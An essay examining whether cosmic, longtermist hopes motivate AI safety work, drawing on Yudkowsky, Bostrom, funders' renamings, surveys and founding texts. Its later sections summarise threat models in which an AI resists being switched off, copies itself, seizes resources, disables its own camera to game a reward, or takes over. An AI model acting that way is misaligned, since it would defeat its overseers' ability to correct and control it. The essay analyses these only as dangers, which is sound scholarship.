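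Torres can reply that the change wouldn't be voluntary. In the review, they predict that our species would be "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and ultimately eliminated". If so, even an equivalence theorist should object strongly. But the only support in the quotations for this prediction of coercion is the ambiguous remark about the park. Torres also asks readers to value our species "as an end in itself", which sounds more like a further-loss view. Someone who holds that view could regret the end of *Homo sapiens* even if nobody was harmed. Like longtermists, they would then be objecting for the sake of something beyond the people now alive, although the two sides value different things.

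### Silence as evidence

Critics quote Bostrom's passages about galaxies as proof that cosmic hopes drive AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly leave galaxies out of their book, and Torres treats the omission as concealment. If both mentioning galaxies and omitting them support the thesis, no text could count against it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts with a 50% probability that cosmic hopes drive the book's argument. Authors with such hopes might leave them out of a popular book 80% of the time, and authors without them 99% of the time. When the reader finds no such hopes in the book, the probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.99), or about 45%. The omission could raise the probability only if authors with cosmic hopes were more likely to leave them out than authors without any, which is hard to believe.

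The fall is small because a book for general readers, like Yudkowsky's article in TIME, would probably leave out other galaxies anyway. Defenders therefore can't prove much from the omission either.

Torres can reasonably answer that the interviews already establish the hopes, so leaving them out of the book was a choice. It probably was. Yudkowsky and Soares decided what to present to general readers, just as a vegetarian doctor might write a book about processed meat and heart disease without mentioning her views on slaughter. Her readers might like to know those views, but they would still have to judge her claims about heart disease by the medical evidence, and they couldn't tell from her silence whether she wrote the book to protect patients or animals.

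Evidence against the claim about motives would have to come from cases where concern for living people and hope for a cosmic future lead to different choices. Faggella's question was such a case, and Yudkowsky's answer favours Torres. The proposed ban isn't, because Yudkowsky and Soares write that backing off is the best way both to keep their loved ones safe and to improve the long-term future. Their support for it therefore can't show which aim matters more to them. We would learn more from whether they would accept a permanent ban if the only alternative was to let companies race ahead. Private letters from before they had a public to persuade would also help.

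Torres mentions that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings because it expects superintelligence to arrive so soon. This suggests that people there seriously expect to die before they grow old, which would be enough to make most people want a ban. An organisation with this policy could still hope that humanity will settle space.

The claim that the argument needs cosmic hopes is much easier to test, because one person who accepts the argument without those hopes is enough to refute it. Torres does so in the review, writing that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", although they doubt that anyone is close to building one.

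### "Not yet" and "never"

The charge of concealment is strongest on what Yudkowsky and Soares want in the long run. Torres quotes the book's statement that "Humanity could still decide not to build it", which many readers will take to mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Torres contrasts this with a footnote from a 2024 MIRI report, according to which it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. The supplement confirms this: "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday."

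Soares has gone further elsewhere, calling it a catastrophically bad idea to give up superintelligence permanently, partly because aliens, or an AI they built, would probably overpower a humanity that didn't have it. So the case for eventually building superintelligence rests partly on a cosmic premise, though the case against building it now does not.

But Torres goes too far in saying that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible". In the supplement, they reject that and recommend backing off for the foreseeable future. MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?* develops Yudkowsky's idea that smarter people might solve alignment during the wait. He and Soares suggest using biotechnology to make some people one or two steps smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, so that they could tell a real solution from a tempting mistake. These people might then need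 years or decades to work out how to build a superintelligence instead of growing one.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this plan one option among several, and admit that people could reasonably worry about a power grab. They also describe it as creating "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". Torres doesn't mention the plan in the review, but critics who accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of eugenics could cite this passage as clear support.

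Torres, like the campaign group Stop AI, wants a permanent ban, partly out of doubt that anyone can ever solve alignment. Torres cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares guaranteeing the safety of a system that keeps rewriting itself to building a perpetual motion machine. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a similar law against lasting alignment, so the comparison isn't a proof. Torres is still entitled to ask for better reasons to think that alignment is possible, especially from people who would one day stake everyone's life on it.

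Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares all want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence now, but they would disagree about what to do after a successful shutdown. If a group of enhanced researchers announced in 2060 that they had solved alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want to consider building a superintelligence, while Torres would want to keep the ban. MIRI proposes that people who disagree about human enhancement "shake hands" on the shutdown and argue about the rest later. That makes sense to anyone who fears dying within a few years. But the countries that sign a treaty must decide how long it will last and who may end it, and people asked to campaign for the ban should know that two of its leading advocates hope to see it lifted.

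## Evidence about motives outside the texts: Musk, funders and surveys

Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not settle what motivates them, and critics say cosmic hopes drive many other people in AI too. Torres argues in the Jacobin interview *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally* that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to digital beings replacing biological humans. Jacobin adds that this vision helps explain their obsession with AGI.

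To test a claim about people's motives, we need to know how they spend their money and what reasons they give when asked. We also need to distinguish the people who build AI from the people who try to make it safe. A billionaire's hopes may explain why he started an AI company, but not why a graduate student studies whether language models deceive their users.

### Musk's endorsements

On 24 May 2022, Elon Musk retweeted a link to "Astronomical Waste", in which Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety before speed. The tweet he shared called the paper "Likely the most important paper ever written". In *How Elon Musk sees the future* (Salon, 2022), Torres makes clear that these words came from the original tweet. A year later, in Truthdig, Torres wrote that Musk had retweeted the link "along with the line", wording that many readers will have taken to mean that the praise was Musk's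 own.

Musk wrote the other endorsement himself. In August 2022 he recommended MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* quotes him calling it "a close match for my philosophy".

Torres concedes that not every retweet is an endorsement, but thinks this one was, partly because Musk had already recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That seems reasonable, but it is much harder to show that any of these texts changed what Musk did. Torres lists the founding of SpaceX among the actions that Musk's worldview shaped, but that was in 2002, a year before "Astronomical Waste" appeared. And when Musk called a new book a close match for his philosophy, he presumably held that philosophy already.

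Musk's statements about his own companies support the claim that cosmic hopes drive companies to build AI far better than Altman's remark about galaxies does. In a TED interview that Torres quotes, Musk said his driving philosophy was to "expand the scope and scale of consciousness", both biological and digital, so that we can better understand the universe. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX was merging with xAI, his AI company. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that their mission was to make "a sentient sun" and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". He also gave a commercial reason, predicting that space would be the cheapest place to run AI computing within two or three years. But he had talked about expanding consciousness before xAI existed, so he didn't invent the idea to sell the merger.

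Musk's record is poor evidence about AI safety. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and announced xAI a few months later. He seems to want the future that longtermists describe but seems to lack Bostrom's patience about reaching it. The Conversation similarly calls his record "choppy" when measured against the commitments of Effective Altruism, which began with helping the global poor.

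### Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, whose remark about climate change opens the Current Affairs essay, has had a more direct influence on AI safety. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger than any other technology investor, although Musk was far better known for worrying about it. According to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from a Singapore AI conference, he co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety.

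Tallinn also helped fund AI development. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, because he thought AI was a threat and hoped to steer it. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said.

Jaan Tallinn's stake in DeepMind was fairly small. Commenting on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had missed the first funding round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, although he worried that another AI company would add to the competition. By April 2023 he thought his plan had failed, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

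Tallinn's story supports the critics' important point that people who feared AI helped to create some of the companies now racing to build it. It also shows how a founder's ideas can spread. Tallinn was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. When Anthropic was choosing its board, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run Yudkowsky's institute and had interviewed Beckstead about the far future.

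But Tallinn says he was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI could redesign itself to be more and more capable. This idea is part of an argument that AI is dangerous, and someone can believe it without having any opinion about space. His investments don't show whether he was worried about people alive now, their distant descendants, or both.

### What the large funders say

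Open Philanthropy, for years the main foundation funding work on AI risk, used to state publicly that it was interested in the far future. In a 2021 announcement, Holden Karnofsky, one of its two chief executives, wrote that he had increasingly focused on "causes directly aimed at affecting the very long-run future". It also listed a grant of $163,830 to the researcher Rose Hadshar under "our focus area of longtermism". These pages come from people deciding which work to fund, so critics who want evidence about recent motives could quote them instead of Bostrom's papers from twenty years ago.

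Since then, funders have changed several of the names.

| Earlier name | Later name | Year of change |
|---|---|---|
| EA Community Growth (Longtermism), a team at Open Philanthropy | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | 2023 |
| Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, Open Philanthropy's AI programme | Navigating Transformative AI | 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, at EA Funds | Transformative AI Fund | 2026 |

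Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* shows the first of these new names in use by December 2023, for a grant of about $4 million. Tom Barnes, in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, guessed that worries about longtermism's public image caused almost all of the change. If he is right, some funders kept their old motives and stopped advertising them, which is close to what Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. Barnes also expected the new wording to attract more donors and workers, since nobody wants a global catastrophe. He could be right about this too, in which case the field would gradually fill with people who don't share the old motives.

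The later changes are harder to explain as a retreat from longtermism. Shortly before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it wrote in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that "Navigating Transformative AI" better described the full range of its work, and that the vast majority of that work still aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. Its page for the programme, which Longterm Wiki has copied, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control as the dangers. Someone could worry about all of these without ever having thought about the far future. Longterm Wiki still describes the page as longtermist, on the grounds that AI could be transformative "within decades", so some people evidently use the word for any concern that extends more than a few years ahead.

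In a footnote to its announcement on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy also wrote that some of the work could count as "mitigating the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes". This sounds like the lost "potential" in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it could refer to curing cancer as easily as to settling the galaxy.

EA Funds gave mainly practical reasons for replacing its Long-Term Future Fund. It expects far more money to reach the field and thinks too few organisations can spend it. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's purpose is to support work on transformative AI, chiefly by reducing "global catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems".

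Grants could be better evidence of a funder's motives than names. A foundation might pay for tests of whether a model deceives its users because it cares about living people, the next billion years, or both. A grant to study how distant generations should divide up the galaxy makes sense mainly for a longtermist. Barnes worried that projects like the galaxy study, which don't reduce any catastrophe, would lose funding under the new wording. If they did, the change would be more than public relations. Coefficient Giving said when it announced its new name that its relationship with Effective Altruism would stay the same.

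### What effective altruists believe

Surveys can reach people who have never written a paper to quote. In the largest of these surveys, the *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss 2024), about 3,000 effective altruists rated causes in late 2022. They also said how much they agreed with several statements, including four that the same people tended to agree with.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed |
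|---|---|---|
| Effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I'm comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact projects | 66% | 19% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I am then more likely to have no impact | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the expected value in the future comes from digital minds or other nonbiological beings | 27% | 43% |

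Effective altruists were divided on the first statement, a fairly strong form of longtermism. More of them somewhat agreed or somewhat disagreed than took a middle position. The last statement is the closest to the future Torres describes, and barely a quarter accepted it.

Critics can still find support in these answers. People who agreed with the four statements tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower. The same beliefs were much more weakly associated with support for preventing pandemics or nuclear war, which could also kill billions of people. If concern about AI came only from a wish to keep living people safe, it would be odd for belief in the value of digital minds to be linked to concern about AI but mostly not to concern about pandemics.

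Together, the four statements accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how strongly people preferred longtermist causes to poverty and mental health. In the discussion below the results, Moss added that comfort with long shots predicted this preference about as well as longtermism did. He suspects the people who favor longtermist causes and those who favor poverty and mental health differ more in what evidence they trust than in how much they care about the distant future. People who spend years in the movement may also pick up both its concern about AI and its philosophy, without either causing the other.

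Jamie E and Moss also report that 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to a "longtermist" cause. This figure is weak evidence about motives because, as they warn, they counted AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war as longtermist whatever a respondent's reasons were. Only 46% agreed with the longtermist statement, so if roughly the same people answered both questions, at least one respondent in six gave such a cause their highest rating without agreeing with the statement.

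A later round of the survey asked people to divide the movement's resources. Those who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as large a share to causes labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". But someone who only feared dying in a catastrophe would also have had to choose that label.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a smaller survey, advertised on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, of about 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment research. Only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they predicted that more than 40% of the community would. This doesn't contradict the larger survey, because a person can think the far future matters most and still want the movement to spend its money on malaria, and because AE Studio left out alignment researchers, who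 may be keener on longtermism than other members.

### What AI safety researchers say

Many AI safety researchers are not effective altruists, and much less is known about their reasons. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a separate AE Studio survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which covered personality, moral outlook, the best research methods and when AGI might arrive. The alignment researchers scored lower on compassion than the effective altruists did, but a general compassion score doesn't show whether someone is motivated by cosmic futures.

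*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might develop, what could go wrong and what the field should do about it. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, though the experts disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. A person could hold any of these opinions about the danger out of concern for their own children or for people living in a trillion years.

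For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter calling for a pause why they had signed it. They emailed 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including computer scientists, law professors and executives. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter, is devoted to existential risk, but most of those who answered did not expect the apocalyptic outcome described in parts of the letter. They were worried about misinformation, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hardly any expected the pause to happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

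Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased, and many of the signatories were not safety researchers. The study still gives reason for caution about quotations. If people sign a short letter for reasons its text barely mentions, nobody can safely infer a whole field's reasons from a philosophy paper that many people in the field have never read.

The people building AI also have varied motives. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun, a journalist who reports on the industry, describes some who are sincerely optimistic, some who believe the technology is inevitable, some who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some who want to build a worthy successor to humanity. The last group fits Torres's account very well, but we can't tell from Sun's reporting how large it is.

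### Longtermists and extinction in 2026

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (May 2026) described a change among people who had been longtermists for years. Ten years earlier, they had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, but now many worried more about a small group using AI to seize extreme power. Hutchinson, a longtermist herself, was puzzled, because extinction is permanent and hardly anything else that people do has predictable effects in a trillion years.

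Some of the explanations she collected concern AI. Current models understand human requests better than many people expected, so alignment looks more promising. Progress has also been gradual enough for ambitious people to see what superintelligence could do for them, but perhaps too quick for governments to adapt. Others are social. Hutchinson suspected that longtermists might be emphasising the concentration of power partly because it appeals to allies who don't share their interest in the distant future.

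MacAskill replied with a more radical reason. He thought that the human species would probably survive an AI takeover, since the machines would need almost no resources to keep some people alive, and that even if it didn't, the AI would almost certainly go on to settle the stars. He concluded that "AI safety is about who we want to guide the future". He estimated a less than 1% chance that anything before 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading into space.

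In 2026, MacAskill, a leading longtermist, explained the purpose of AI safety in terms of who controls a future among the stars. Critics could hardly find a better recent quotation. But the discussion also shows that people with cosmic hopes and people who fear for their lives can want different things. Someone who fears for their life sees an AI that kills everyone as the worst outcome, whatever it builds afterwards, while MacAskill considers human survival less important than the values of whoever shapes the future.

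He also reported a survey of 16 people at an Existential Security Summit that February, warning that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Asked where a very capable person should work, they ranked the concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth and space governance last of nine. The low rank for space governance is surprising if these people care most about space, though they may think that nobody can do much about it yet.

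MacAskill guessed that AI safety still receives ten to a hundred times as much money and talent as work on the concentration of power, so the wider field has not followed the longtermists, at least not yet. Tristan Katz, another participant, thought the field had been full of longtermists when it was young and strange, and had become less so as ordinary people started to worry about AI. This is plausible, but it was only his impression. Jordan Arel suggested another possibility, that some people who care about extinction have just stopped calling themselves longtermists.

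### Living for ever, and other private reasons

Some motives are personal rather than cosmic or impartial. One LessWrong user wrote a post that considered accepting a higher existential risk for a better chance of personal immortality. A person with this motive wants AI to be safe enough not to kill them, but also to arrive before they die of old age. Bostrom later modelled much the same trade-off for everyone alive.

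Like Yudkowsky's hope of defeating death, this motive is transhumanist but doesn't depend on space. It can also make someone less cautious. A reader of the post objected that their own life hardly mattered when every future generation, more than 10^50 lives, was at stake. Another replied that values might keep changing even after researchers solved alignment, so solving it might not secure those lives, while delay could let billions of living people die. The first reader reasoned as critics say people in AI safety do, but we can't tell from the thread how many others reason this way.

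Many people must also have more ordinary private reasons. Haggstrom wants to reach 65, and most parents would like their children to outlive them. People also need jobs. EA Funds cites an estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, and expects much of the early spending to go towards a good outcome from the arrival of advanced AI. A field with that much money will attract people who just want interesting, well-paid work.

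### A question that would separate the motives

None of these surveys includes a question about whether AI safety researchers do their work for people now alive, for a cosmic future or for themselves. A better survey could include this one: "Suppose you learned that humanity will die out painlessly around 2200, whatever anyone does. Would you still work on AI safety?" Someone who wants to protect people now alive would have good reason to say yes, because AI could still kill those people next year, while someone who works for the sake of 10^58 digital lives would have almost no reason to continue.

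A companion question could test self-interest by having researchers imagine that they and everyone they love were certain to survive while the rest of the world remained in danger. In the same survey, engineers at AI companies could be asked whether they would still want to build AGI if nobody could ever leave the Solar System.

The choice of respondents would matter as much as the wording. AE Studio recruited its researchers through forums where longtermism is a familiar topic. A fairer survey would randomly sample the researchers who wrote the roughly 1,290 safety papers that Silva's figures imply for 2025. It would have to be anonymous, because many of them will have read Torres and will know which answer looks better. People are also bad at predicting what they would do in strange circumstances. If most researchers said they would carry on, critics could no longer say that the hope of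 humanity reaching the stars keeps them working, though some might still have that hope.

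## How the founding texts argue when read whole

Nobody has yet asked a representative sample of safety researchers why they do their work, but anyone can read the field's founding texts. Critics mostly quote papers about the value of the future. The early papers on why AI might be dangerous are mostly different ones, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote most of those too.

### Choosing the texts

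A fair selection of texts needs a rule that ignores whether they mention space, because it would be easy to collect only texts that do or only texts that don't. One such rule covers the years from 2000, when Yudkowsky founded his institute, to 2016. It includes every text that introduced an argument about the danger of AI, or a list of problems in making AI safe, that later researchers adopted.

At least eight texts count as founding texts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky's design for a benevolent superintelligence, gave the field one of its first names, "Friendly AI". Bostrom cites it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky reached an academic readership with *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited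 for Oxford University Press. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites two more papers for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power: *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The other three date from the years when machine learning researchers began to join the field. Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's research agenda in "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (2014), and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities listed problems that researchers could study in existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which criticises the list, still calls it a "commonly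 cited taxonomy".

The rule leaves out Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which has only a short paragraph on AI, although several of these texts use the term it defined.

| Text | Do cosmic futures appear? | Does the argument for danger use them? | Does the argument for priority use them? | Is harm to living people a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yes, at length | No | A little | Yes |
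| Bostrom, 2003 | Yes | No | A little | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | In passing | No | A little | Yes |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Not as a hope | No | No such argument | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Yes, as something an AI would pursue | As an example | No such argument | Yes |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, at length | As a measure of what an AI could gain | Yes | Yes |
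| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No | No | No | Yes |

Cosmic futures appear in five of the eight texts, so critics are right that the theme is there. But none of the eight depends on a happy civilisation in space to show that AI is dangerous. Only *Superintelligence*, in the box about 10^58 lives, relies heavily on one to show how much is at stake.

### Yudkowsky's plan of 2001

Yudkowsky assumes that an AI able to improve its own design could become superintelligent within weeks or hours. It could then invent nanotechnology, which would give it "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thinks its programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, so they should build an AI that wants to find and correct those mistakes. If an AI doesn't want to, a serious error in its goals could be fatal for everyone. His argument depends on how fast AI improves, how much power intelligence brings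 and how well people can shape a machine's goals.

He also explains why designers should prepare for such a powerful AI when a weaker one might come first. An AI that controls a city's traffic could affect the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, while one with nanotechnology could affect "billions of lives and humanity's entire future". He writes that, by strict utilitarian arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second AI should count as much as the certainty of the first. He says he is "not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian", but thinks the calculation illustrates a valid point, that stakes should be weighed as well as probabilities.

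Yudkowsky's figure of 0.1% makes sense only if he was counting people alive at the time. There were about six billion people in 2001, and 0.1% of that is six million, roughly the number of people on the city's roads. Had he used even Bostrom's later figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, the equivalent chance would have been less than one in a billion. He mentions humanity's entire future, but the calculation works only without it. This is the closest the text comes to Bostrom's arithmetic about existential risk.

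The same text is full of hopes that fit Torres's description. Yudkowsky thinks that, if all goes well, a friendly superintelligence will probably become a kind of operating system for the Solar System and prevent anyone from harming anyone else without consent. Everyone would be able to choose between staying on Earth and becoming a digital mind with "a six-billionth share of the Solar System". He looks forward to endless growth in intelligence and character, and to "life without bound, without end". Critics who want to show that AI safety began among transhumanists could quote several pages of this, which would be much stronger evidence than a Twitter reply from 2023.

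Yudkowsky proposes dividing the Solar System among the people already alive, not creating as many happy minds as possible. He worries that people might copy themselves so quickly that everyone ends up poor, so he suggests that nobody should create a new person without giving that person enough resources to live on. He also says it would be fair to leave the Earth to people who want to remain human, if enough of them do. A total utilitarian might accept these rules for practical reasons, but Yudkowsky justifies them by appealing to fairness and individual choice.

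He argues for working on AI first by comparing it with other dangerous technologies. A friendly AI could help people survive nanotechnology, he says, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to protect them from AI. This argument ranks one possible cause of extinction above another. It doesn't rank AI above poverty or disease, and it would apply equally to someone who cared only about the next fifty years.

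Yudkowsky uses Bostrom's whole definition of existential risk here, but he classes most kinds of unfriendly AI as a "bang", or sudden extinction. That part of the definition doesn't require anybody to become posthuman.

His policy advice supports Gebru and Torres better than his arithmetic does. He rejects regulation because he thinks a committee would probably enforce bad theories of friendliness, and he says no government could stop AI while computers kept getting cheaper. He wants people to build a friendly AI soon after it becomes feasible. The Singularity Institute made much the same argument in a later summary of its case, saying that the benefits of AI and the competition to build it would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. So one of the field's founding texts is a plan to build superintelligence, which is what Gebru and Torres accuse the AI companies of pursuing in the name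 of safety.

But by 2023 Yudkowsky wanted the kind of worldwide ban he had dismissed as hopeless in 2001. He kept some of his hopes about the stars but reversed his advice about what to build, so those hopes alone can't explain the advice.

### Paperclips and petunias

Bostrom makes a similar case in his paper on the ethics of advanced AI, published in 2003, the same year as "Astronomical Waste". He argues that the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to achieve almost any goal and defeat any attempt to stop it, and that it "could kill off all other agents". It need not share human motives. If programmers accidentally gave it the goal of making paperclips, it would convert "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories, so people would be dead before it reached space.

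Most of the benefits Bostrom describes are for people who already exist or soon will. A superintelligence could end disease and poverty and let people live indefinitely. He wants at least all humans, and probably many animals, to receive a significant share of what it can provide. He says even a tiny share might be enough for "a very long and very good life". These hopes are transhumanist, but he doesn't count the people who might one day live around other stars.

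He nevertheless recommends building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argues that humanity will probably have to face the risk from AI sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could then protect people from nanotechnology. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and nanotechnology a 10% chance. If AI comes first and then removes the other danger, people have an 80% chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both dangers unaided, with a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8).

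The conclusion reverses if safety researchers would use the extra time well. If waiting lowered the risk from AI to 10%, the chance of surviving both dangers would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The dispute doesn't depend on the number of future people, since everyone wants the higher chance of survival. Bostrom does describe nanotechnology as a threat to the long-term survival of intelligent life on Earth, but the comparison doesn't require any concern for the long-term future.

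Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is about why people misjudge the danger of AI. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) observes that few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, and that the danger is that they might press it while confident that it does something else. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike. This fails for AI, because two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia.

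He compares AI researchers who combine programs without understanding the result to alchemists trying to make gold. Civil engineers can't predict how every possible bridge will behave, but they can design one they know will hold. He wants AI researchers to do the same. He argues that not knowing how to make an AI friendly needn't kill anyone, as long as people realise they don't know.

The chapter's best-known remark is that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since they are made of atoms it could use for other things. Bostrom had made almost the same point on the Extropians' mailing list nine years before. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as warning that everyone could die if an AI were even slightly better off with our atoms. The chapter also describes an AI that learns the wrong idea of happiness and covers a galaxy in tiny smiling faces. The image is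 cosmic, but the AI has already failed the people on Earth, as in the paperclip story.

### Space as part of the danger

Omohundro begins with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, try to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each would help it play more or better chess. He calls these tendencies "drives" and thinks they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems with almost any goal.

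Bostrom develops the idea in 2012 with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, because most can achieve more if they survive, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gain resources.

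Bostrom's section on resources says a great deal about space. He writes that a superintelligence without rivals would probably launch self-copying probes and spread in every direction until the expansion of the universe stopped it. Even an AI that cared only about one small region could use other galaxies to build computers that improved its planning or to strengthen its home's defences. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips might use unlimited resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

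The paper therefore describes a future that spans the observable universe, but as a forecast of what an AI would do. Bostrom doesn't call it a future worth having. He says people should worry because an AI seeking resources may eliminate whatever threatens its goals. He adds in a footnote that people might be such threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

The danger doesn't disappear if spaceflight is impossible. An AI confined to Earth would have fewer resources to choose from and might have more reason to take the ones people need. MacAskill's view that machines would probably spare some people, because doing so would use so few of their resources, is more convincing if the machines can also use the rest of the galaxy. On this point, someone who doubts that anyone will ever reach the stars could have slightly more reason to fear AI.

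### Cleaning robots

The two technical agendas contain even less that critics could quote. Soares and Fallenstein start from Omohundro's point about resources and Bostrom's about goals, and infer that most goals would give a superintelligence reasons to oppose human interests. They then turn to mathematical questions about how a system should reason about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, how it can trust a more capable successor, and how programmers could build a system that doesn't resist correction. MIRI wanted answers because it expected superintelligence, but the problems are the same whether the purpose is to protect eight billion people or 10^58.

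Amodei and colleagues distance their argument from superintelligence. They cite Bostrom's 2014 book as an example of public discussion about extreme scenarios, but write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully. They define an accident as harm that a system causes because its designers specified the wrong goal, trained it badly or made some other mistake in building it.

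"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans offices as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. It might throw away someone's phone because nobody can check every decision, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out new methods. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. Each mistake illustrates a research problem, and the paper proposes ways to study all five.

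Amodei and colleagues give reasons that anyone could share. They expect AI systems to control industrial machinery and health services, where even small accidents could hurt people and destroy justified trust in the technology. They say the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge" but that it is prudent to prepare for more powerful systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" puts MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and says that those groups had done little on modern machine learning. Yet its acknowledgements thank Ord, Beckstead and Karnofsky for helpful discussions, and one of its six authors had a grant from a Future of Life Institute programme. The paper doesn't mention the far future, but that can't show that none of its authors cared about it. The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The paper does show that researchers could define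 a large part of the field without mentioning the far future.

### Whether newer work is different

Belfield, who accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but not of newer longtermists, says that Bostrom liked to show that his argument worked even on extremely cautious assumptions. This led Bostrom to make counterintuitive claims about tiny reductions in risk. Belfield thinks people should use realistic numbers, and suggests that good policies, such as stronger arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1% to 10%.

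Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives five kinds of reason to prevent extinction. An existential catastrophe would harm people alive now and destroy humanity's future. It would break a partnership with earlier generations, who passed on what they had built, and it would show that humanity lacked virtues such as prudence and patience. If there is no other intelligent life in the universe, losing humanity might also have cosmic significance. A reader who rejects total utilitarianism can still accept most of these reasons.

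Ord also proposes a "long reflection", a period in which a safe humanity would think carefully about what to do with its future. Belfield argues that if people then decided never to leave Earth or become posthuman, longtermists needn't consider it a disaster. But under Bostrom's 2013 definition, even a carefully considered decision to stop progress counts as permanent stagnation. The change since then answers part of the objection to the word "potential".

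But Ord still hopes for a cosmic future. He devotes a chapter to humanity's potential, including the settlement of other galaxies, and the last of his five reasons is explicitly cosmic. His other reasons are useful for testing whether his argument depends on such a future, but less useful for deciding whether that future inspires him.

Belfield's reply is also an awkward defence of AI safety, because if the problem lies in Bostrom's early work and later authors corrected it, the problem was there when the field began. A better defence of the early years is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky kept their argument that AI is dangerous largely separate from their claims about the value of the future.

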